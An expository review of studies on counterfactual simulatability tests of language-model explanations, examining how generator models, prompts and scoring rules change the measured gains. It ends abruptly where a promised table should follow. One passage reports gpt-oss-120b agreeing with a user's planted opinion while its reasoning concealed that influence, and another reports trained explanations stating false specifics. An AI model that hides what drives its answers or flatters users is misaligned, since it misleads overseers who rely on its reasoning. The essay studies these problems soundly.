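# How LLM-written counterfactual questions and explanations depend on prompts and generator models

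## What is a counterfactual question test, and which parts do language models write?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. Users can ask the model to explain an answer, and the explanation usually reads well, but its accuracy is harder to check. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody usually knows the true causes of a model's behaviour, so there is nothing to compare the explanation with.

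A counterfactual question test checks whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers. The reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts how the model will answer an altered version of the question or a follow-up to it. If the explanation makes these predictions more accurate, it contains usable information about the model's behaviour. In many recent studies, language models write the new questions and often make the predictions too, so a result about one model can depend on several others.

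The idea predates today's chatbots. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two exercises for human subjects. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out how to change the input to get a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, adapted the counterfactual exercise by editing the inputs themselves and asking people to predict the new outputs, which scales better than asking people to devise the edits. Their 32 undergraduates predicted the behaviour of small classifiers, first without explanations and then with them. Without explanations, their predictions were correct for about 63% of the edited inputs. Only one of the five explanation methods produced a statistically significant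 improvement, of roughly 9.5 points.

### A BLT in Casablanca

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) extended the test to free-text explanations by language models. In their opening example, GPT-4 is asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca. It answers "yes" and explains that Casablanca is in Morocco, that for religious reasons people in this Muslim-majority country rarely eat pork, and that bacon is pork.

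Anyone who reads this explanation will expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answers "no". The explanation misleads the reader about how the model will answer, even though it is coherent and its background facts are correct.

Researchers have to repeat this one case over many questions to get a measurement, and they choose a model, a prompt or both at nearly every step.

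| Step | Who carries it out | What the researchers choose |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and explain the original question | Target model (the model under evaluation) | The prompt; whether the explanation comes before or after the answer |
| Write the counterfactual questions | Generator, people, or an existing dataset | The generator; the generation prompt; how many questions |
| Remove unsuitable questions | Judge or predictor | The model, its prompt, the rule for exclusion |
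| Foresee the target model's answers | Predictor (a person or a model) | The predictor; its instructions; whether it may decline to guess |
| Answer the counterfactual questions | Target model | The prompt; one answer or many repeated ones |

Chen and colleagues took most of their original questions from StrategyQA, a dataset of yes/no questions that require several facts at once. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both the target models and the generators, which wrote ten counterfactual questions per explanation. The generation prompt contained seven worked examples and asked for a follow-up question "that you can confidently guess the robot's answer to". So the generator was given the explanation before writing, and its instructions steered it towards questions with predictable answers.

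Crowd workers then predicted the model's answers from its explanation, even where the explanation was wrong. For example, if a model has claimed that omnivores can use chopsticks, the worker should expect it to answer "yes" for pigs. Questions were excluded as "unsimulatable" if the explanation implied no answer, which left about 59% of the StrategyQA questions. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a user's post, GPT-4 replaced the workers. It agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, though the workers did not agree very well on that task.

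The labels come from the target model. For a question about how hard it is to buy pork belly in Morocco, the label is GPT-4's answer, whether or not it is correct. Karvonen and colleagues take this further by sampling many answers. In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After an edit renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. One model proposed that edit, other models judged the cases and filtered out confounded or unstable ones, and yet another model served as predictor. The choice of edits to try still depends on the generator's opinion, although the labels do not.

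A study can also do without a generator. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) paired real records of patients, employees and census respondents with other records that differed in at most two features. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used only human-written questions, with a second question about the same Wikipedia passage as the follow-up. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) used a generator but kept only the questions on which the target model and the predictor disagreed about the correct answer. This selects for behaviour that is surprising given the predictor's own answer, which is close to the opposite of what Chen and colleagues requested in their prompt.

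### Precision, generality and gain

Chen and colleagues defined two scores, both over the questions that survive the filter:

**precision** = simulatable questions where the prediction matches the target model's answer ÷ all simulatable questions

**generality** = 1 − average similarity between two simulatable questions

The formula for generality measures similarity by word overlap or by the distance between numerical representations of the sentences. An explanation that humans do not eat meat applies to more varied questions than one that Muslims do not eat pork, so it should score higher on generality. In practice, the formula measures how varied the generator's questions are.

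Precision does fall when explanations are badly wrong. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But precision can be high even when the explanation doesn't help, because the predictor might have guessed correctly anyway. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a related test, where language models predict a text classifier's output on new inputs. The predictors scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Always naming the correct class would have scored 50%, because the test used equal numbers of right and wrong classifier outputs. The predictors were mostly solving the task themselves, and the explanations changed their predictions little.

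For this reason later studies run the prediction twice and report the difference:

**gain** = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide by the room for improvement:

**normalized gain** = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

In an invented example, a test has 20 questions, all simulatable. The predictor gets 13 right without the explanations (65%) and 16 with them (80%). Precision is 80%, the gain is 15 points, and the normalized gain is 0.15/0.35, or 43%. Another generator then writes 20 easier questions for the same explanations, and the predictor gets 18 right without them and 19 with them. Precision rises to 95%, the gain drops to 5 points, and the normalized gain rises to 0.05/0.10, or 50%. All three scores change even though the target model and its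 explanations stay the same. The 50% also depends on just one additional correct answer, which illustrates a warning from Mayne and colleagues that normalized gain becomes noisy when the denominator is small.

Across 18 target models, gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalized gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. A normalized gain of 100% is often impossible because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, whose normalized gain was 35.6%, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach only an estimated 77.8%.

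### Simulatability, faithfulness and plausibility

Counterfactual simulatability, the property these scores measure, is easy to confuse with plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. For example, a judge who consults a program's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend may mistake a convincing explanation for the program's actual reasoning, with legal consequences for the defendant.

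Two studies found that an explanation's plausibility is a poor guide to its simulatability. Chen and colleagues had people rate how plausible explanations were and found almost no correlation (0.012) between the ratings and the explanations' precision. The raters agreed moderately with one another (0.388), so noise in the ratings cannot explain the result. Hase and Bansal had already found that users' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

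Researchers disagree more about how simulatability relates to faithfulness. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be human. A model's raw weights would be a perfectly faithful account of it but useless to a reader. Mayne and colleagues go further and use normalized gain to measure faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict behaviour on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued against inferring faithfulness from users' performance. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to spot the errors and do better at their task, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached its output.

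Their example concerns judging whether an output is right, which is easier to game than predicting answers to new questions, but the objection still applies here in a weaker form. A good forecast shows that the explanation contained predictive information, but that information need not describe the process inside the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes all current measures of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Gain is best read as one of these proxies, and it directly measures only how useful an explanation is for prediction.

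### Why researchers let models write the questions

Chen and colleagues cite cost as the reason for having language models write the questions. Each explanation needs several new questions that bear on what it claims, so a person would have to read every explanation and write questions for it. A fixed list wouldn't work because changing the target model or its prompt changes the explanations. Models also make larger studies feasible. Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of explanations of behaviour found in real user conversations, at roughly one to two dollars per complete investigation.

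Ordinary benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models, also face saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score near its ceiling and their scores are too close to tell apart statistically. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, add that questions leak into training data and that experts are expensive. They had models write 16,669 new test items across four subjects. The generator model also writes the answer key for these items, whereas a counterfactual test takes its answer key from the target model.

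### What the score depends on

The score therefore depends on the target model, the prompt for its explanations, the generator, the generation prompt, the predictor and the predictor's instructions. Papers usually report it as a property of the target model alone. For instance, Chen and colleagues' main finding is that language models' explanations have low precision, about 80% on two-way choices.

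How much explanations improve prediction can depend heavily on the predictor. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave two models the same explanations and questions. Chain-of-thought explanations, which are written before the answer, raised prediction accuracy by an average of 30 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 15 points for the stronger GPT-4.1. The gain was 2 points for 28 volunteers, who worked on a smaller set with explanations written before and after the answer.

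Some of this difference comes from a scoring rule. The model predictors could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while the volunteers had to choose "yes" or "no" every time. In one condition, GPT-3.5-turbo guessed on 44% of questions without the explanation and on 77% with it. Its accuracy rose from 36% to 66% over all questions, but only from 81% to 85% on the questions it attempted. Most of the gain therefore came from answering more questions.

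The questions also matter, and researchers have measured both how results change with the generator and whether models do better on tests they wrote themselves. Mayne and colleagues argue that the validity of any such evaluation depends on the choice of counterfactuals, and that unconstrained model-written edits are often irrelevant or unlike real data. A question can also depend on information missing from the explanation, as in a worked example from Chen and colleagues' generation prompt. The explanation gives a pea's weight as about a gram, and the follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. To predict the target model's answer, the predictor must know what weight that model would assign to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

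Both teams that used generators for StrategyQA list this dependence as a limitation of their work. Hong and Roth write that, for the parts of their study that rely on generated material, "results may depend on the chosen prompts and models." Chen and colleagues state that their evaluation depends on the distribution of the generated questions, and that language models most likely do not cover every question an explanation bears on. They would let a model's users and developers decide which distribution matters to them.

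## How much does the result change when a different model or method writes the questions?

Chen and colleagues listed this dependence as a limitation, and later experiments found that it was large. Hong and Roth kept the explanations fixed and changed the source of the questions. Swapping one language model for another changed the gain by about 6 points in their clearest case. When they used simple edits instead of free generation, the gain ranged from 1 to 23 points. Hase and Potts then found that a training method that worked very well on one kind of question had almost no effect on another.

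### An early comparison of question writers

Chen and colleagues used StrategyQA to compare questions from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a mixture of the two, and Polyjuice, an older tool built on the small model GPT-2. Polyjuice rewrites a sentence according to a chosen type of edit and isn't given the explanation. The researchers measured how varied the questions were and what share a reader could answer from the explanation. One figure differs in the 2024 proceedings version of the paper.

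| Source of questions | Variety, by word overlap | Variety, by sentence representation | Answerable, 2023 version | Answerable, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.0 | 24.6 | 52.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4 | 58.9 | 25.3 | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| Mixture | 66.2 | 29.6 | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| Polyjuice | 33.6 | 15.1 | 55.9% | 55.9% |

The variety columns are generality scores. The same pool of explanations has a word-overlap score of 33.6 with Polyjuice and 66.2 with the mixture, so generality scores can be compared only between studies that use the same generator.

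The share of answerable questions was 53 to 59% in the 2023 version and is 56 to 63% in the later one. The later figure for GPT-3.5 is more believable, because the share for a mixture of two question sets should fall between the shares for each set. The mixture's share, 58.7%, is between the later figures of 56.1% and 62.7% but above both of the older ones.

Polyjuice did about as well as GPT-4 on this measure, although GPT-4 had read the explanation and been told to write predictable questions. This is probably because Polyjuice's small edits stay so close to the original question that the explanation still applies. GPT-4's questions were more varied.

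These results don't show whether precision depends on the generator. Chen and colleagues pooled the questions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before computing precision, so their figure of about 80% isn't broken down by question writer. Their comparison of target models is also harder to interpret because different explanations get different questions. GPT-4's explanations were 5.5 points more precise than GPT-3.5's on StrategyQA, but some of that difference could come from the questions.

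### Seven question sets for the same explanations

Hong and Roth directly tested the effect of changing the model that writes the questions. They also used StrategyQA, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B write one set of questions each. The prompt included the original question and a yes/no answer but not the explanation, so the questions could not follow an explanation's wording.

They built four more sets with controlled edits, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims that speakers should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear:

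- A presupposition flip adds an imagined condition meant to reverse the answer. One original question asks whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The new one asks the same about Oscars modified to match a pin's size, shape and weight. GPT-4 wrote these questions too, but under step-by-step instructions.
- Lexical substitution replaces the key term with a synonym or a broader term from WordNet, a database of word relations.
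- Scalar adjustment replaces a word such as "all" with a weaker or stronger one such as "some", using lists the researchers drew up by hand.
- Added context attaches one or two supporting facts from the dataset to the question.

The table shows how the weaker predictor, GPT-3.5-turbo, and the stronger predictor, GPT-4.1, performed when given GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations. Accuracies are percentages, gains are percentage points, and normalized gains are calculated from the published accuracies.

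| Questions | GPT-4.1 without explanation | GPT-4.1 with explanation | Gain | Normalized gain | Gain, GPT-3.5-turbo | Normalized gain, GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-3.5 | 48.8 | 69.3 | 20.5 | 40% | 30.1 | 47% |
| By Llama-3.3 | 60.2 | 78.2 | 18.0 | 45% | 30.0 | 56% |
| By GPT-4 | 66.0 | 80.9 | 14.9 | 44% | 33.1 | 63% |
| Presupposition flip | 53.0 | 71.6 | 18.6 | 40% | 30.7 | 46% |
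| Lexical substitution | 34.8 | 49.9 | 15.1 | 23% | – | – |
| Scalar adjustment | 32.9 | 56.3 | 23.4 | 35% | – | – |
| Added context | 82.2 | 83.2 | 1.0 | 6% | 21.5 | 54% |

The dashes replace results that are internally inconsistent. Declining to guess counts as an error, so a predictor's accuracy must equal the share of questions it attempts multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. Several rows in the paper's appendix break this rule, and a few contain impossible results. For example, with GPT-4's post-hoc explanations and lexical substitution, GPT-3.5-turbo is reported to have predicted 35.8% of answers correctly while attempting only 33.2% of the questions. In the rows kept here, the reported accuracy is within about one percentage point of the calculated value.

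This affects one of the paper's conclusions. Hong and Roth report that their edits tend to give more stable gains than model-written questions, and that lexical substitution gave the weaker predictor its largest gain in four of six settings. Three of those four results fail the same check by more than a point. For GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations, the reported gain is 33.2 points with lexical substitution and 33.1 with GPT-4's own questions, but the other figures in the lexical substitution row imply a gain of only 27.8.

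### The ceiling effect

On the three language models' questions, the stronger predictor gained less from explanations when its accuracy without them was higher. This is a ceiling effect: GPT-4's questions were the easiest to predict without explanations, so they left the least room for improvement and produced the smallest gain.

Normalized gain, which corrects for this, changes the order. GPT-3.5's questions go from the largest of the three gains to the smallest, and the gains move closer together, ranging from 40 to 45%. With the weaker predictor, the correction spreads the results further apart. The raw gains on the three sets differ by only about 3 points, while the normalized gains range from 47 to 63%. With that predictor, GPT-4's questions produce the largest gain for GPT-4's explanations by either measure, but with the stronger predictor they produce the smallest raw gain.

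The ceiling is clearest with added context. GPT-4.1 predicted 82.2% of these answers correctly without an explanation, so explanations could add at most 17.8 points. Hong and Roth attribute the weak result with this predictor to that limit, but it can only be part of the reason, because the explanations added just 1 point. The added facts probably helped GPT-4.1 in the same way an explanation would, because a person needs them to answer the original question and a chain of thought usually states them too. GPT-3.5-turbo made less use of the added facts. It predicted 60.3% of the same answers without explanations and gained 21.5 points with them.

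How useful GPT-4's explanations appear depends on the type of question used to test them. With GPT-4.1 as the predictor, the same explanations were nearly useless on questions with added context but produced a gain of 23 points on questions made by scalar adjustment.

### How much of the gain comes from answering more often

Counting declined questions as errors raised GPT-4.1's gains as well as GPT-3.5-turbo's. GPT-4.1 attempted 59.1% of GPT-3.5's questions without GPT-4's explanations and 79.9% with them. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose much less, from 82.6% to 86.8%.

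The contribution of the extra attempts is easy to estimate. Had accuracy on attempted questions stayed at 82.6%, the increase in attempts would still have produced

(0.799 − 0.591) × 0.826 = 0.172

or 17.2 of the 20.5 points. That is 84% of the gain. The same calculation gives 87% for GPT-4's questions and 89% for Llama-3.3's. On the presupposition flips, accuracy on attempted questions actually fell slightly, from 83.1% to 81.4%, so the extra attempts account for the whole gain.

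The explanations were still useful because they led the predictor to attempt questions it had previously declined, and its accuracy stayed about as high on the larger set. But the scoring rule overstates the benefit, since a predictor that has to answer yes/no questions would get about half right by chance.

A rough correction is to treat each question the predictor declined as a 50/50 guess. GPT-4.1's gains on the questions by GPT-3.5, Llama-3.3 and GPT-4 would then be about 10, 9 and 7 points, roughly half the published values. The normalized gains would be almost the same for all three generators, at 33%, 34% and 33%.

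The differences remain for GPT-3.5-turbo. After the same correction, its normalized gains are 37% on GPT-3.5's questions, 43% on Llama-3.3's and 51% on GPT-4's. A coin toss is also only a rough substitute for a forced guess, which could be better or worse than chance. Still, the results suggest that for GPT-4.1, the stronger predictor, the choice among these three question writers mattered mainly because it changed how many answers GPT-4.1 could predict, or would try to predict, before it saw any explanation.

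The three question sets may also agree because all three models worked from the same prompt, and language models may have similar habits when they edit questions. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations based on concepts in a text, gives an example of misleading agreement. Some explanation methods have a language model write altered versions of a text and then compare the outputs. These methods score well when the reference answers come from edits made by people, because people and language models both tend to make the smallest edit that changes the concept. They fail when the reference texts come from a known causal process, in which changing one concept also changes whatever depends on it.

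### Whether the ranking of target models changes

Researchers who compare models may care more about which model comes out ahead than about the size of a gain. With GPT-4.1 as the predictor, GPT-4 ranked first, Llama-3.3 second and GPT-3.5 third for chain-of-thought explanations, whichever of the three language models wrote the questions. GPT-4 led Llama-3.3 by only 1.0 to 2.7 points.

With GPT-3.5-turbo as the predictor, which model's explanations scored higher depended on which model wrote the questions. GPT-4's explanations were ahead of Llama-3.3's by 2.3 points on GPT-3.5's questions and by 4.3 points on GPT-4's own, but Llama-3.3's were ahead by 2.9 points on Llama-3.3's questions. Each of these two models therefore did best, relative to the other, on its own questions. This is weak evidence that a model's questions favour its own explanations, because it is one comparison, the tables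 give no confidence intervals, and the pattern did not appear with the stronger predictor.

Another of Hong and Roth's findings depends more heavily on the source of the questions. They found that explanations generally made predictors less likely to predict that the target model would repeat its original answer, especially when that answer was wrong. For GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations and the stronger predictor, the reduction when the original answer was wrong was 20 to 24 points on the three model-written sets, but only 1 to 8 points on the four edited sets. Llama-3.3's explanations showed no such contrast, with reductions of about 4 points on the model-written questions and at most 5 on the edited ones. The measure records only whether the prediction repeated the original answer, so a prediction that differs from that answer can still be wrong.

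Explanations can mislead stronger predictors, not just help them less. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on behaviour from real conversations, with five predictors ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The target models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions. After training intended to improve the explanations, they helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the trained models made specific claims that were often false. The team suggests that the choice of tasks may explain why Mayne and colleagues, whose questions came from real records, found positive results.

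### What happened when people made the predictions

The 28 volunteers in Hong and Roth's study were all students, and most used language models frequently. They worked on 50 original questions, each with one follow-up from each of the seven sets, and saw only GPT-4's answers and explanations. For each follow-up, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted "yes" or "no", and wrote a short justification. They did this first without the explanation and then with it.

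Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

| Questions | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| By GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| By Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Added context | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% | +4 |
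| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | +2 |

In this sample, the explanations helped people a little on the edited questions and not at all on those that language models wrote freely. Each row covers only 100 questions, so a change of 1 point is a single prediction, and the margin of error on each accuracy is roughly 10 points either way.

Matching the same predictions before and after the explanation makes the comparison only slightly more sensitive. The largest change was the 6-point gain for added context. At best, six predictions went from wrong to right and none went the other way, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the explanations had no effect. If seven improved and one got worse, the figure would be 7%. With seven question types, a result like that is likely to turn up somewhere by luck. The study can't establish which question type benefits most, and even the overall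 gain of 2 points is too small to distinguish confidently from zero. The volunteers also saw the explanations only in the second phase, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the question a second time.

The differences in starting accuracy are far larger than this noise. People predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers correctly after scalar adjustment but only 36% after a presupposition flip, which is worse than random guessing. A question set that is easy for a model to predict is not necessarily easy for people. On the questions GPT-4 wrote, people were right 46% of the time, while GPT-4.1 was right 66% of the time on the full set of these questions, even with its declined guesses counted as errors.

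The volunteers' written justifications suggest why the type of question matters. Explanations helped when the follow-up question depended on something the explanation had stated. For example, one volunteer used a remark about the National School Lunch Program, which offers free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, to predict the answer to a question about guaranteed school lunches. When the follow-up barely differed from the original question, volunteers already expected the same answer, so the explanation added nothing.

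Explanations did not help when the follow-up question changed a condition the explanation hadn't addressed. One volunteer read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align" and was unsure what the model would answer after one of those conditions changed. Some explanations turned correct predictions into wrong ones. A volunteer who read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often each problem occurs. But the cases make it plausible that the benefit of explanations depends on how many of the questions ask about something the explanation covers.

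### Planted hints and general questions

The most striking difference between types of question comes from an experiment in which Hase and Potts trained models to write chains of thought that help a predictor foresee the models' answers. The method rewards reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. When the reasoning leads to a wrong one, the model rewrites it, and the training then favours successful versions and penalizes the failures.

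Hase and Potts applied the method to two kinds of counterfactual question. For the first kind, they planted a hint in the original question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and removed it to make the counterfactual. For the second kind, a language model wrote a related question after seeing six worked examples, for instance by asking about a different entity or changing "most" to "least".

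In one example, a woman ate the last donut after her husband had said he was saving it. The prompt asks whether this was wrong and adds, as a hint, that the user thinks it was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user, and its reasoning gave no sign that the user's opinion had decided the answer. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would normally call the act wrong but would adjust its response to the user's view. A predictor can tell from this that the answer would change if the opinion were removed.

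The main experiment used gpt-oss-120b as the target model, Qwen3-235B-A22B as the predictor, and four datasets on logical inference, moral judgement and law. The predictor's score rose by 31 to 48 points on planted hints, and its accuracy rose by about 2 points on model-written questions.

These two numbers are not on the same scale, although the paper's abstract calls the headline improvement of 35 points on hints "accuracy points". The score for hints is the G-mean, which combines two rates:

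**G-mean** = √(share of hint-driven answers detected × share of other answers correctly left alone)

The same improvement can look much larger in G-mean than in accuracy. In an invented example, a hint changes the model's answer on 20 of 100 questions. At first the predictor detects 2 of the 20 and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 82% and its G-mean is √(0.10 × 1), or 32%. After training it detects 16 of the 20, again with no false alarms. Accuracy rises by 14 points to 96%, while the G-mean rises by 57 points to 89%. Hase and Potts chose the G-mean because accuracy depends strongly on how often the hints work. As a result, a 35-point gain on hints is not seventeen times as large as a 2-point gain on general questions.

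Other results confirm the gap. On the logical inference dataset, training raised the share of hint-driven answers that the predictor detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. For the model-written questions, Hase and Potts compared the predictor with one that saw the original answer but not the reasoning. The advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on logical inference and from 1.5 to 3 points on one of the two moral datasets. On the other two datasets, the predictor without the reasoning improved as well, so training had made the model's answers easier to predict without making its reasoning more informative.

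On MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, training raised the G-mean for hints by 35.2 points but did not improve prediction on model-written questions. The ceiling effect may be partly responsible. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the target model and the predictor disagreed, and these were much harder to find for MMLU. The predictor therefore started with higher accuracy on this dataset, even without the reasoning.

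Hase and Potts also tested a version in which the original question had no hint and the counterfactual question had one of six. The model's reasoning on the original question had to describe how it would react to a hint it had not been given. The trained model, a smaller one called gpt-oss-20b, guessed which hint to discuss, and its reasoning did not help the predictor when the guess was wrong. They suggest that model-written questions may cause the same difficulty, because they can change the original in many ways that the target model cannot predict.

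The result also depended on the kind of hint. When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B-A22B on hints in favour of an answer, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72%. With hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, it rose only from 53% to 57%, even though they trained the model on exactly those hints. Training on planted hints did not carry over to model-written questions, or the reverse, so they had to train a separate model for each.

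## How does the wording of the generation prompt shape the questions?

A generation prompt works as a sampling rule. A model can write many different questions in response to one prompt, and it will write some kinds far more often than others. A change of wording changes these frequencies, and the test score is an average over whatever questions come out:

**expected score** = sum over all possible questions of (chance that the generator writes the question under this prompt × score on that question)

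Suppose a predictor is right on 95% of questions that swap in a similar object and 60% of questions that change a condition. Its score is 88% if the prompt produces 80% swaps, but 74% if another prompt produces only 40% swaps, even though the target model and its explanations are the same. Generating more questions with either prompt makes the score less noisy but does not remove this difference.

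### What the generator reads

The prompt determines what information the generator receives. Chen and colleagues included the explanation. Hong and Roth made almost the same request but left out the explanation and the worked examples. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included the explanation but not the original input.

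| Study | What the generator reads | What the prompt requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Question, answer and explanation | A follow-up whose answer the generator can guess confidently |
| Hong and Roth | Question and answer | The same |
| Limpijankit and colleagues, news | Explanation | Varied news articles whose summaries the generator can guess confidently |
| Limpijankit and colleagues, medicine | Explanation | Patients' questions that contain the symptoms in the explanation |

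A generator given the explanation can write questions that test a specific claim in it, even a false one. The question about whether pigs can use chopsticks is a good test only because the model's explanation includes the claim that omnivores can. The answer "yes" alone gives no reason to expect another "yes" for pigs. A generator given only the answer has to rely on general knowledge, so its questions may not test any of the explanation's claims.

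But questions based on an explanation tend to cover only what the explanation mentions. If a model leaves out the factor that really decided its answer, nothing in the explanation leads the generator to ask about it. Such questions are better at exposing false claims than omissions.

Limpijankit and colleagues extended the test from yes/no answers to news summaries and medical advice. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so they checked whether it contained the right elements. GPT-4 Turbo explained its output, wrote three new inputs per explanation and split the explanation into points, such as "major outcomes of the event". Student annotators looked for each point in the new input and in the model's new output. An input counted as simulatable only if it contained every point, and precision was the share of points that appeared in the output. For medical advice, the annotators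 looked for the patient's details in the question and for the suggested actions in the advice.

| Result | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable inputs | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |
| Generality | 0.49–0.52 | 0.20–0.26 |
| Precision | 0.81–0.89 | 0.51–0.59 |

The ranges cover explanations written before and after the output. The team suggests that models explain themselves better on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones. The prompts could also explain the gap in generality. For news, one prompt required the explanation not to reveal the article's topic, and another required the generator to vary the content. For medicine, the generator had to repeat the patient's symptoms, so questions based on the same explanation were bound to be similar.

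The gap in precision is harder to attribute. When the team generated outputs with the original explanation in view, precision was 1.00, so outputs that follow their explanations do score well. That check doesn't show whether the new inputs were a fair sample. In the paper's example of how much a small addition can matter, a person with chest pain during exercise might be advised to exercise less intensely, but to stop taking a high-caffeine supplement if the question mentions one. The medical prompt neither requested nor ruled out such additions, so their frequency depended on the generator.

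### Asking for answers the generator can guess

Chen and colleagues asked the generator for follow-up questions whose answers it could "confidently guess", because they discarded questions that an explanation did not settle. But this wording favours predictable questions and so discourages borderline ones, where a reader might most need the explanation.

None of these studies ran one generator with and without this phrase, which would be the direct test. The closest comparison is in Hong and Roth's data, where GPT-4 wrote two sets of follow-ups to StrategyQA questions. The prompt for one set contained the phrase. The prompt for the other set, the presupposition flips, asked for a reversed answer and gave steps and examples. The accuracies below show how often the predictor correctly predicted GPT-4's answers before seeing any explanation.

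| Measure | "Confidently guess" prompt | Reversal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4.1 attempted | 76.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1's accuracy, all questions | 66.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4.1's accuracy, attempted questions | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy, all questions | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Volunteers' accuracy | 46% | 36% |

Changing the prompt while keeping the same generator lowered GPT-4.1's starting accuracy by 13 points. Switching between the three generators that shared the "confidently guess" prompt changed it by up to 17 points, so the prompt can matter about as much as the generator. However, the two prompts differ in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of that phrase. The volunteers' 10-point difference could also be due to chance.

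The phrase also doesn't specify who should be able to guess the answer. The generator can rely only on its own predictions, and another language model's predictions are more likely to match them than a person's are. That may be why GPT-4.1 did well on GPT-4's questions while the volunteers did no better than chance.

Asking for questions with the opposite answer also does not guarantee getting them. The label flip rate, the share of questions on which the target model's answer differs from its original one, was 53.4% with the reversal prompt and 52.5% for the questions GPT-4 wrote freely. Measured against the dataset's correct answers instead of the model's own, the rates were 62.9% and 53.5%. The instruction therefore had some effect on what the right answer was, but little on how often the target model's answer changed.

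### Asking for the smallest edit

The clearest evidence that a request can greatly change what models generate comes from a related task, in which models edit an input to explain their own predictions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to edit an input so that they would have given the opposite answer. An edit is **valid** if the model gives the opposite answer when given the edited input in a new conversation. A valid edit is **minimal** if no smaller edit would have worked.

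Ordinary text allows too many edits for anyone to find the smallest one. The team therefore built three small datasets that contained every combination of two to four features. The income dataset had 1,920 imaginary people, one for each pairing of an age from 17 to 96 with one of 24 levels of education. Each model first predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The researchers then knew exactly which changes would reverse its prediction, and could measure how far each proposed edit overshot:

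**distance** = average over features of (size of the change ÷ the feature's full range)

**excess distance** = distance of a valid edit − distance of the smallest valid edit

In an invented example, a model predicts a low income for a 25-year-old, and the smallest change that reverses the prediction is to make the person 33. If the model proposes 65, the edit is valid but has an excess distance of (65 − 33)/79 ÷ 2, or 0.20. If it proposes 29, the edit is smaller but doesn't change the prediction.

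The basic prompt only asked for data that would reverse the answer. The second prompt also asked for the smallest change that would do so, and explained how to calculate distance. These are averages over the seven models, calculated from the published results:

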